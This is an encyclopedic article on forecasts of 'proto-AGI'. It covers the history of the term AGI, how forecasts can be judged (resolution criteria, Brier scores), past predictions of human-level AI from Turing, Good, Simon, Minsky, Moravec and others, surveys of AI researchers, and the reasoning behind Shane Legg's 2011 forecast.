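# Forecasts of proto-AGI and how to judge whether generalist AI agents fulfil them

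## What proto-AGI means and what a forecast of it contains

"Proto-AGI" is an informal name for an early, weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with some of the breadth of human intelligence but well below human skill. In December 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, most of it learnt, that could also solve simple problems, including some new to it. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single program that could play video games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some readers concluded that Gato was Legg's proto-AGI, a few years late. Others doubted that it was general in any interesting sense, since it had learnt by copying demonstrations and, they argued, could not work through the consequences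 of a plan before acting. The two groups disagreed partly about Gato and partly about what Legg's words required.

### Where "AGI" comes from

Most people who use the term AGI mean AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a similar definition alongside one from 1997 by Mark Gubrud, who was writing about future technology and its risks. Gubrud described "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can reason with general knowledge and replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations.

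The researchers who made the term popular came up with it separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and who made the 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

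"Strong AI" was the obvious alternative to the term "AGI". Goertzel disliked it partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to existing programs, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given it a meaning to do with minds. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, make a similar distinction, using "strong AI" for a conscious mind and "AGI" for broad ability. Someone who forecasts proto-AGI is therefore not predicting that it will be conscious.

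Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who felt their field had become too narrow. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to anything else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. The researchers wanted systems that could take on new tasks without a programmer's help. They also saw that someone could fake this with a "big switch statement", a set of separate narrow programs, one per task, behind a simple selector. Such a system could pass a long list of tests while being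 no more general than its parts. The same worry applies to any forecast that lists abilities, which is why the words "one system" matter so much in Legg's.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates, distinguishes several meanings of "general". No AGI researcher has proposed a machine that solves every problem, though critics sometimes attack that idea. The most common reading is a machine that solves every problem people can solve. A mathematical reading covers every problem that a computer could solve in principle. Wang and Goertzel (2007) describe a system that "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". By this last definition, a system can be general even if, like a small child, it is still bad at nearly everything.

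The prefix "proto" refers to that possibility. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and skill as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but clumsy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on this basis that AGI arrived with those models. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-authored, uses both dimensions to define levels of AGI and holds that breadth without reliable performance is not enough.

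Because AGI has so many meanings, a bare claim that it has arrived is hard to assess. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and call the term a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies raise money and avoid accountability. Their complaint is strong against a bare announcement but weaker against a forecast like Legg's, which lists abilities that one can look for without first defining AGI.

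### What "proto-AGI" has meant

AGI researchers applied the term "proto-AGI" to software before Legg's forecast. In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe PetBrain, a program from about 2010 that controlled a virtual dog in an online world. They called it "an interesting proto-AGI software system". They did not intend it to match human or even animal intelligence, but they had designed its components with human-level AGI in mind.

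PetBrain is an example of a broad system from before such systems relied mainly on learning. When a user told its dog to grab the red ball, a parser analysed the grammar and hand-written rules converted the result into logical relations. The program then searched its record of what the dog had perceived for a fetchable red ball and chose the nearest. If the user mentioned a tree and a ball and then said "Grab it", PetBrain ruled out the tree, because a dog cannot grab a tree. To answer questions, it used more hand-written rules to turn stored facts into English. When those rules failed, the dog replied, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it". The dog could learn some behaviour through imitation and reward, but much of its language came from programmers. Goertzel and colleagues regarded those rules as a stopgap.

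In this usage, a proto-AGI is an early piece of a planned design. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a rebuilt version of the framework underneath PetBrain, which also aims at human-level AGI. A workshop description for the AGI Conference likewise refers to "proto-AGI pipelines". Legg instead uses the term for a system with certain abilities, whatever its design, and requires the system to have learnt them, which PetBrain's language ability would not have satisfied.

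Later uses are looser. Some people offered "proto-AGI" as a compromise label for Gato, and others have applied it to large language models. Posts in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* carry the older title "Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI", as if the terms were interchangeable. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) uses "Proto-AGI" to mean human-level skill at every cognitive task done on a screen, and expects it between 2031 and 2034. Someone using that definition and someone using Legg's could differ by a decade on when proto-AGI arrives, even if they agreed on what every machine can do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg now talks about "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. That is also a much higher bar than the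 one he set in 2011.

### How a system comes to have learnt abilities

The systems that people now compare with Legg's description are neural networks, which are long calculations made of simple steps. Each step is done by a unit, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2. A common kind of unit passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A large network stores what it has learnt in billions of weights.

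Training sets the weights. A computer compares the network's output with the output its designers want, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this a great many times. Often the desired outputs are recordings of people or other programs doing the task well, and the network learns to imitate them.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards instead of copying an expert. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Adams and colleagues proposed a test for AGI that fits this pattern. A system would see and hear a video game, press the controls, and receive the score as its only reward. It would have to succeed at many games, including some that its developers had never seen. The hard part is working out which of many earlier actions raised the score, because an action may affect it only much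 later.

Either kind of training can produce a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. In the tennis-like video game Pong, a policy takes the screen image and returns "up", "down" or "stay".

Gato and most current language models are transformers, networks that process sequences of tokens. A token can represent a fragment of a word, a small patch of an image or the movement of a robot's joint. For each position in the sequence, the transformer calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. It then gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens make it practical to build a generalist agent, one trained system that perceives and acts in many different kinds of task, because engineers can convert words, pictures and movements into tokens and train one network on all of them. Such a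 system doesn't visibly switch between programs, but its single set of weights could still hold many skills that don't help one another.

Engineers can also fine-tune a trained network, which means changing its weights by training it further on a small amount of new data. With in-context learning, the network picks up a task from examples in its input, and its weights stay the same. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* describes generality as, among other things, carrying knowledge into new settings without retraining for each task, so a system that needs fine-tuning every time would fall short of that.

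Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A system's score can also depend on the software that connects it to the test. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, an agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Whether a forecast of at least 80% came true would therefore have depended on which software was used, a detail that few people would have thought to specify.

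### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast that other people can check needs an event, a date, background conditions and a way of deciding whether the event has happened. The date can be a deadline or a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by each year. Background conditions are the circumstances the forecast assumes, such as the absence of a nuclear war. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI into types, treat conditional predictions as a separate type. One of their examples is that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, which nobody can test until such AI exists. The way of deciding covers who judges, on what evidence, and how well the system has to perform. Forecasting platforms write these rules down as resolution criteria.

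An invented case shows how much the judgement of a forecast depends on each of its parts. Suppose that on 1 January 2030 a roboticist writes, "Within five years a robot will be able to tidy a bedroom, if funding holds up." In 2032 research funding falls by a third. In October 2034 a company films its robot tidying a mock bedroom in the company's laboratory. The robot had practised in the same room, and it succeeds in seven of ten attempts. The company publishes the film and the results in February 2035.

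| Part left vague | Reading that favours the forecast | Reading that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Event: "a bedroom" | Any bedroom will do, including the practice room | The robot must tidy a bedroom it has never seen |
| Date: "within five years" | The robot did it in October 2034 | Nobody outside the company could check until February 2035 |
| Background: "if funding holds up" | A cut of a third is not a collapse | The cut breaks the condition, so the forecast is void |
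| Way of deciding: not stated | One success on film is enough | The robot must succeed nine times in ten before an outside observer |

Two readers can agree on every fact here and still reach opposite verdicts, and a strict reading of just one point is enough to change a favourable verdict. A carefully specified date doesn't make up for a vague event. The roboticist could have settled all four points with a few more sentences in 2030, whereas by 2035 everybody knows which reading helps whom.

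Even when the wording of a forecast is settled, whether the event happened, whether it happened on time, and whether the forecast was good are separate questions. Suppose that everyone accepts the strict readings of the event and the test, that funding never fell, and that a robot first meets them in 2037. The event has then happened, but late. Whether the roboticist forecast well depends on how confident the forecast was and on what the alternatives were, since a colleague who expected no such robot before 2060 was further off.

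The Brier score is a common way to score a forecaster's confidence when it was given as a number. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event did not happen by the deadline, a roboticist who had given it a 60% chance would score 0.36, and one who had been certain it would happen would score 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A single score is mostly luck, and it takes many forecasts to show whether the events a forecaster calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

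The three answers can differ in the same way for Legg's forecast. If Gato met the description, the event happened in 2022, more than two years after the deadline at the end of 2019. It is harder to say how much that miss should count against Legg, because he wrote only that he expected to see a proto-AGI by then and gave no probability.

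## Early predictions of human-level AI and how they turned out

When Legg made his forecast in 2011, researchers had been putting dates on human-level AI for about sixty years. Most of the famous dates have now passed. The original texts are more varied than people often suggest when they cite them to show that such forecasts are always too optimistic. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky also denied making the most extravagant prediction attributed to him.

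### Turing and the imitation game

Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and has to decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A computer could meet this standard by misleading about three interrogators in ten, while one that was indistinguishable from a person would mislead about half.

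Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he did estimate what a machine would need to play the imitation game. Guesses at the brain's storage ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favoured the low end, assumed that most of it held visual impressions, and concluded that 10<sup>9</sup> digits would be enough. Machines in 1950 could already store 10<sup>7</sup>. Speed was no obstacle, because electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining obstacle was programming, since Turing wrote only about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working steadily at his pace would need roughly fifty years to write 10<sup>9</sup> digits, even if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple "child" program and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments.

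Storage grew much faster than Turing's prediction required, but by 2000 no program could play the imitation game as well as he had predicted. Language models have since passed five-minute versions of it. They acquired most of their ability through training, which is closer to Turing's proposal to teach a child program than to his idea of having sixty programmers write the full program by hand.

### Good's moving dates

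Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the research funder Open Philanthropy Project, traced a series of predictions by the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good to their sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. The central dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he wrote, so the predicted arrival stayed roughly two decades away.

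In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build one in the twentieth century. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

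Good's 1962 argument for an early date started from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. He inferred that the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. He estimated the cost at 10<sup>8.7 ± 1</sup> dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. Good assumed, without giving evidence, that what took evolution longer would be harder for engineers. He predicted the design better than the date, since he expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

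### Generalising from recent successes

In a 1957 lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Reasoning from what computers had just begun to do, they expected the range of problems these machines could handle to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". They gave no year for this, but they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

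A forecaster using this method notes that machines have recently gone from no success to some success, assumes that the remaining problems resemble the solved ones, and projects the recent pace of progress forward. The assumption about the remaining problems was wrong. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline, but its skill was confined to chess.

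By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy". Programs that succeeded on small problems ran into a combinatorial explosion on larger ones, because the possibilities multiply at every step. With 30 options at each step, a program looking three steps ahead must consider 27,000 sequences, and one looking six steps ahead must consider 729 million.

Simon's other famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, as *Timeline of AI timelines* does, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also found the surrounding passage less bold than the quotation. Simon was discussing what would be technologically possible, and he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings,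 such as operating earth-moving equipment. Even so, machines in 1980 were far from able to do all the work a person could do.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating "artificial intelligence" would be "substantially solved". He based this on machines that could already play games, learn to play them, and handle some mathematics and ordinary language.

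Many accounts also include a bolder prediction from 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites the article as an example of the claim that AI is just around the corner. But the quotation may not be genuine. Minsky denied it when it appeared, wrote a rebuttal, and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot described in the article, said that Darrach had invented many quotations or taken them out of context, and had described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky may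 still have said something similar, but the 1967 passage is safer to judge because it is in his own words.

Some people were sceptical at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but concluded that it was largely correct.

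### Extrapolating computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the optimists had overlooked how much computation intelligence requires. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were sufficient and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was working on robot vision, and his computer was far too slow for even simple vision tasks.

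He therefore estimated the power of the brain and asked when people could buy a computer to match it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

1. The human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it takes 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second to match the retina.
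3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.
4. Human-like machines make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. If the fall in computing prices continues, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, or a thirtieth of that figure. Deep Blue played about as well as the champion, Garry Kasparov, which is consistent with the figure if Kasparov's brain used its computing power at about one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. Moravec found that efficiency plausible but had no independent measurement of it, so the check is weak.

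His estimate of the brain's computing power had grown from 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second in 1974 to 10<sup>13</sup> in the mid-1980s and 10<sup>14</sup> in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. His date for affordable hardware stayed between about 2020 and 2030 because computing prices had begun to fall faster. The method's main attraction is its tolerance for error. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the date by only three years and four months.

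Forecasts based on hardware are weakest where they infer intelligence from computing power. By 2004, several supercomputers exceeded 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the brain from twenty years earlier, and no human-level AI had appeared. Moravec had already argued that nobody would tie up such expensive machines to imitate one person, and that AI research had to wait for cheap computing. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala make the more basic objection that forecasters can often predict "grind", the result of steady work and money, but can rarely predict insight. An argument from hardware therefore needs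 a reason to think that AI requires no new insights, and many such arguments lack one.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied largely on the same hardware trend to predict the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a deadline of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely.

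Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction was wrong, which few of the others did. He reported a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away, while a minority thought computers might fall short by ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubled every year, closing a gap that size would take 33 years. Vinge expected that if the minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

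Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, grouped computing with biological evolution and earlier technology as parts of one accelerating process. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" as an example of one that can be checked without rewording. Their assessment is generous, since the result could depend on the length of the test and the skill of the judges.

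### Polling experts

Another method is to poll many people and take the median, or middle, answer. The earliest such poll Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The period is famous for overconfidence, but its well-known quotations come from the people most willing to name an early date, and nearly three-quarters of the researchers polled expected to wait more than 20 years.

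A later poll surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers working on general AI. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, their median estimates for when AI would pass a Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. They also considered three other milestones: passing an online test for third-grade schoolchildren, doing research worthy of a Nobel prize, and reaching superhuman ability. They agreed that superhuman AI would not come first, but on little else about the order of the milestones. When the organisers asked them to imagine $100 billion of extra funding (a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms), their dates moved by only a few years.

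People who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be more optimistic than other researchers, and only 21 took part. Some participants asked which Turing test the organisers meant, and the organisers steered them towards a one-hour version because chatbots might trick judges in five minutes. The group's medians therefore don't apply to the five-minute test in Turing's own prediction. Events in 2020 couldn't have shown the group to be wrong either, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

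### What a collection of predictions reveals

Armstrong and Sotala examined many predictions together. Their database, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute compiled, held 257 predictions from 1950 onwards. They distinguished four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** give a date for a milestone, such as Turing's prediction.
- **Scenarios** describe what would follow if certain conditions held.
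- **Plans** claim that a course of action would succeed, for example that one could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- **Issues and metastatements** concern obstacles or the field as a whole, such as the claim that AI needs a new theory of knowledge.

Their statistics cover the 95 timeline predictions, 62 from experts and 33 from others. Armstrong reduced each to one year for the arrival of human-level AI, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster had given a 50% chance. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. This made the predictions comparable, but it treated different events as the same and discarded the forecasters' uncertainty.

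The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. They put AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 (34%) of their predictions, and non-experts did so in 13 (39%) of theirs. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

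Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added no visible value to predictions of AI. They had reason to expect this, because experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI may wait a lifetime to learn the result. But the data measure how far ahead people placed AI, not how accurate the predictions were. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts could turn out to be more accurate.

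The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts collected in the same effort came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012, which included Legg. Searching other social circles might have produced a different pattern.

### Scoring the surveys of machine-learning researchers

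Forecasts of smaller tasks can be checked sooner. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked leading AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, including folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. She received 352 replies. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander later compared the researchers' median year for a 50% chance of each task with the year in which AI first did it. He counted six tasks that AI did sooner than the researchers expected and six that were late or overdue. His dates show at least seven late or overdue tasks, but the split is still fairly even. Only one task, beating the best human players at Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

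In the summer of 2022, Grace repeated the questions with about 740 researchers, most of them new. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the new median forecasts and none on time or late. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success that soon. AI had already done some of the tasks. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for poker was 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, could do five more tasks that the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away.

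Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. In both surveys, they gave answers of around five to ten years for tasks that sounded moderately hard. Over the six years between the surveys, the median task's expected date moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if the group's beliefs had been stable, and moved six years if the group had always given the same number of years. If he is right, the good results of the 2016 survey were partly luck.

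The answers on human-level AI were also sensitive to wording. In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do so in every occupation, the median was 2138. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives a median of 2059 for the 2022 survey, two years earlier than the 2061 answer. The predicted wait had shrunk by eight years, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.

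Several of the grades are open to dispute. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey marks speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video as done, but his table for the 2022 survey marks them as not done. If both were done, the 2022 researchers' forecasts were too late on eleven tasks instead of nine. Other graders disagreed about whether ChatGPT's history essays would earn high marks. The StarCraft task was to beat the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players but not the champions, so the grade depends on who counts as "the best". The researchers had imagined a system that could write a sorting program from only a specification and some examples, but language models' training data included sorting programs.

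The word "feasible" made grading most difficult, because Grace asked when a leading laboratory could accomplish a task within a year if it chose to, but graders can see only what laboratories have done and published. The researchers' worst miss, on Angry Birds, may reflect a lack of interest, since few people seem to have tried hard at the game. In February 2023, a grading that marked ten tasks as done gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Making all the forecasts 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.29 respectively.

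These grades stop in early 2023, and AI has since proved theorems worthy of leading mathematics journals. The median forecast for that was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. By the end of 2026, the median dates forecast in 2016 will have passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, so a new grading could cover nearly all of them.

### Which predictions could be marked right or wrong

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
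|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Wrong; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | No clear test, since they named no critics and no standard |
| Turing, 1950: a computer misleads 30% of interrogators | About 2000 | Wrong on the date |
| Turing, 1950: people speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | No clear test |
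| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Wrong on any reasonable reading |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Did not happen, though he had called it only "more probable than not" |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | A generation | Wrong if a generation is about 30 years |
| Moravec, 1998: $1,000 buys the brain's computing power | 2020s | One can check the price of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, but not whether that equals a brain |
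| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open, with no agreed test |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Depends on which version of the test counts |

Simon never defined "any work" and Minsky never defined "substantially solved", but machines fell so far short by their deadlines that both predictions were wrong under any sensible definition. Vague wording matters much more when machines come close to what was predicted. Vinge allowed for superhuman intelligence to arise from people working through very intimate links with computers, but he did not say how to judge when such a partnership would count as superhuman, so people could still dispute in 2030 whether his prediction had come true.

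## Shane Legg's forecast of 2011 and what its numbers imply

Shane Legg gave a probability distribution for when human-level AGI would arrive, whereas most earlier forecasters named a year or a range of years. Anyone can therefore calculate the probability he assigned to a particular date. On 31 December 2011, he added a one-sentence forecast of a proto-AGI to that prediction. He had explained his reasons for the dates two years earlier, while a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience group at University College London.

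### The reasoning behind the dates

By December 2009 Legg had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025 for about ten years. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, the idea dates from 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg reviewed his predictions every year on his blog. The review of 7 December 2009, which survives in copies, sets out his case most fully.

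Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, began with a graph of the speeds of the world's fastest computers over the previous fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. Speeds had grown exponentially, and Legg expected them to keep growing at roughly the same rate for another decade, reaching about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020. He thought 10<sup>20</sup> was likely before 2030 even if growth slowed. He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to prevent AGI, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

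Moravec had based his forecast almost entirely on hardware, but Legg also argued that neuroscience would help provide the insights AI still needed. He reasoned that the brain is a working design, and that each discovery neuroscientists made about how it works ruled out some possible designs for an AGI and shortened the search for a good one. He was most interested in reinforcement learning and the cortex.

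Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain learns from reward by temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists also use. The learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward is still to come, and treats any change in that estimate as feedback. Suppose a player expects to finish a game with 5 points, makes a move, and now expects 7. The estimate has risen before any points have arrived, so the player becomes more likely to make that move again. This makes it easier to credit earlier actions for a later reward. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

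The cortex, the brain's outer layer, handles much of perception, language and planning. Legg called it "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that neuroscientists who studied it would help AGI research much for at least five years. He expected the solution to come from machine learning, and guessed that within ten years researchers would have "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to fill the cortex's role in an AGI. Such models build complex features from simpler ones, handle sequences over time, and can predict or produce data like their training data.

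Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk Legg gave to about fifty people in London five weeks before he wrote the post. Legg's last slide listed much the same ideas, this time as assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10<sup>15</sup> operations a second), and researchers would have powerful algorithms for learning in deep networks and a fairly good understanding of the brain's reinforcement learning. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI. The most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops, and superintelligence might appear suddenly. The "nightmare" was that Legg expected nobody would by then have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

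Legg also told the audience about MC-AIXI, a program that had learnt noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a simple version of Pac-Man without being given the best strategy for any of them. This was evidence that one algorithm could learn several different tasks, but the tasks were far simpler than vision or language.

The 2009 post gave a 90% chance that human-level AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, who also studied the future of AI, objected that other people with similar knowledge had very different expectations, and that Legg needed a good explanation of their disagreement to be so confident. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power all at once, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that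 there was probably a selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who chose to study all three subjects. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AGI. Shulman had the stronger argument, because Legg had explained why he trusted his central estimate but not why he thought he and a few like-minded colleagues were so unlikely to be wrong.

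### How the three expectations turned out

Legg's supercomputer prediction was specific enough for a reader to record it on a public forecast-tracking website, and it came close. The fastest machine in the public rankings at the end of 2020 was Japan's Fugaku, at about 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, a little under half of what Legg had predicted. The American machine Frontier passed 10<sup>18</sup> in May 2022, so he was about two years too early. His prediction of 10<sup>20</sup> for 2030 looks less likely by the same rankings, because the record at the end of 2024 was about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> and would have to grow nearly sixtyfold in five years.

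However, LINPACK has become a poor guide to the computing power available for AI. It requires 64-bit numbers, while neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer, and chips can process shorter numbers much faster. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI built in 2024 could reach about 10<sup>20</sup>. Whether Legg's assumption about desktop computers held also depends on precision. Two of the best consumer graphics cards of late 2022 together reach about a sixth of a petaflop with 32-bit numbers, which Legg had used when he estimated the speed of a PC in 2009, but more than a petaflop with 8-bit numbers. Legg was therefore somewhat optimistic by his own measures, but he was right that researchers would have enough computing power to find out which algorithms worked.

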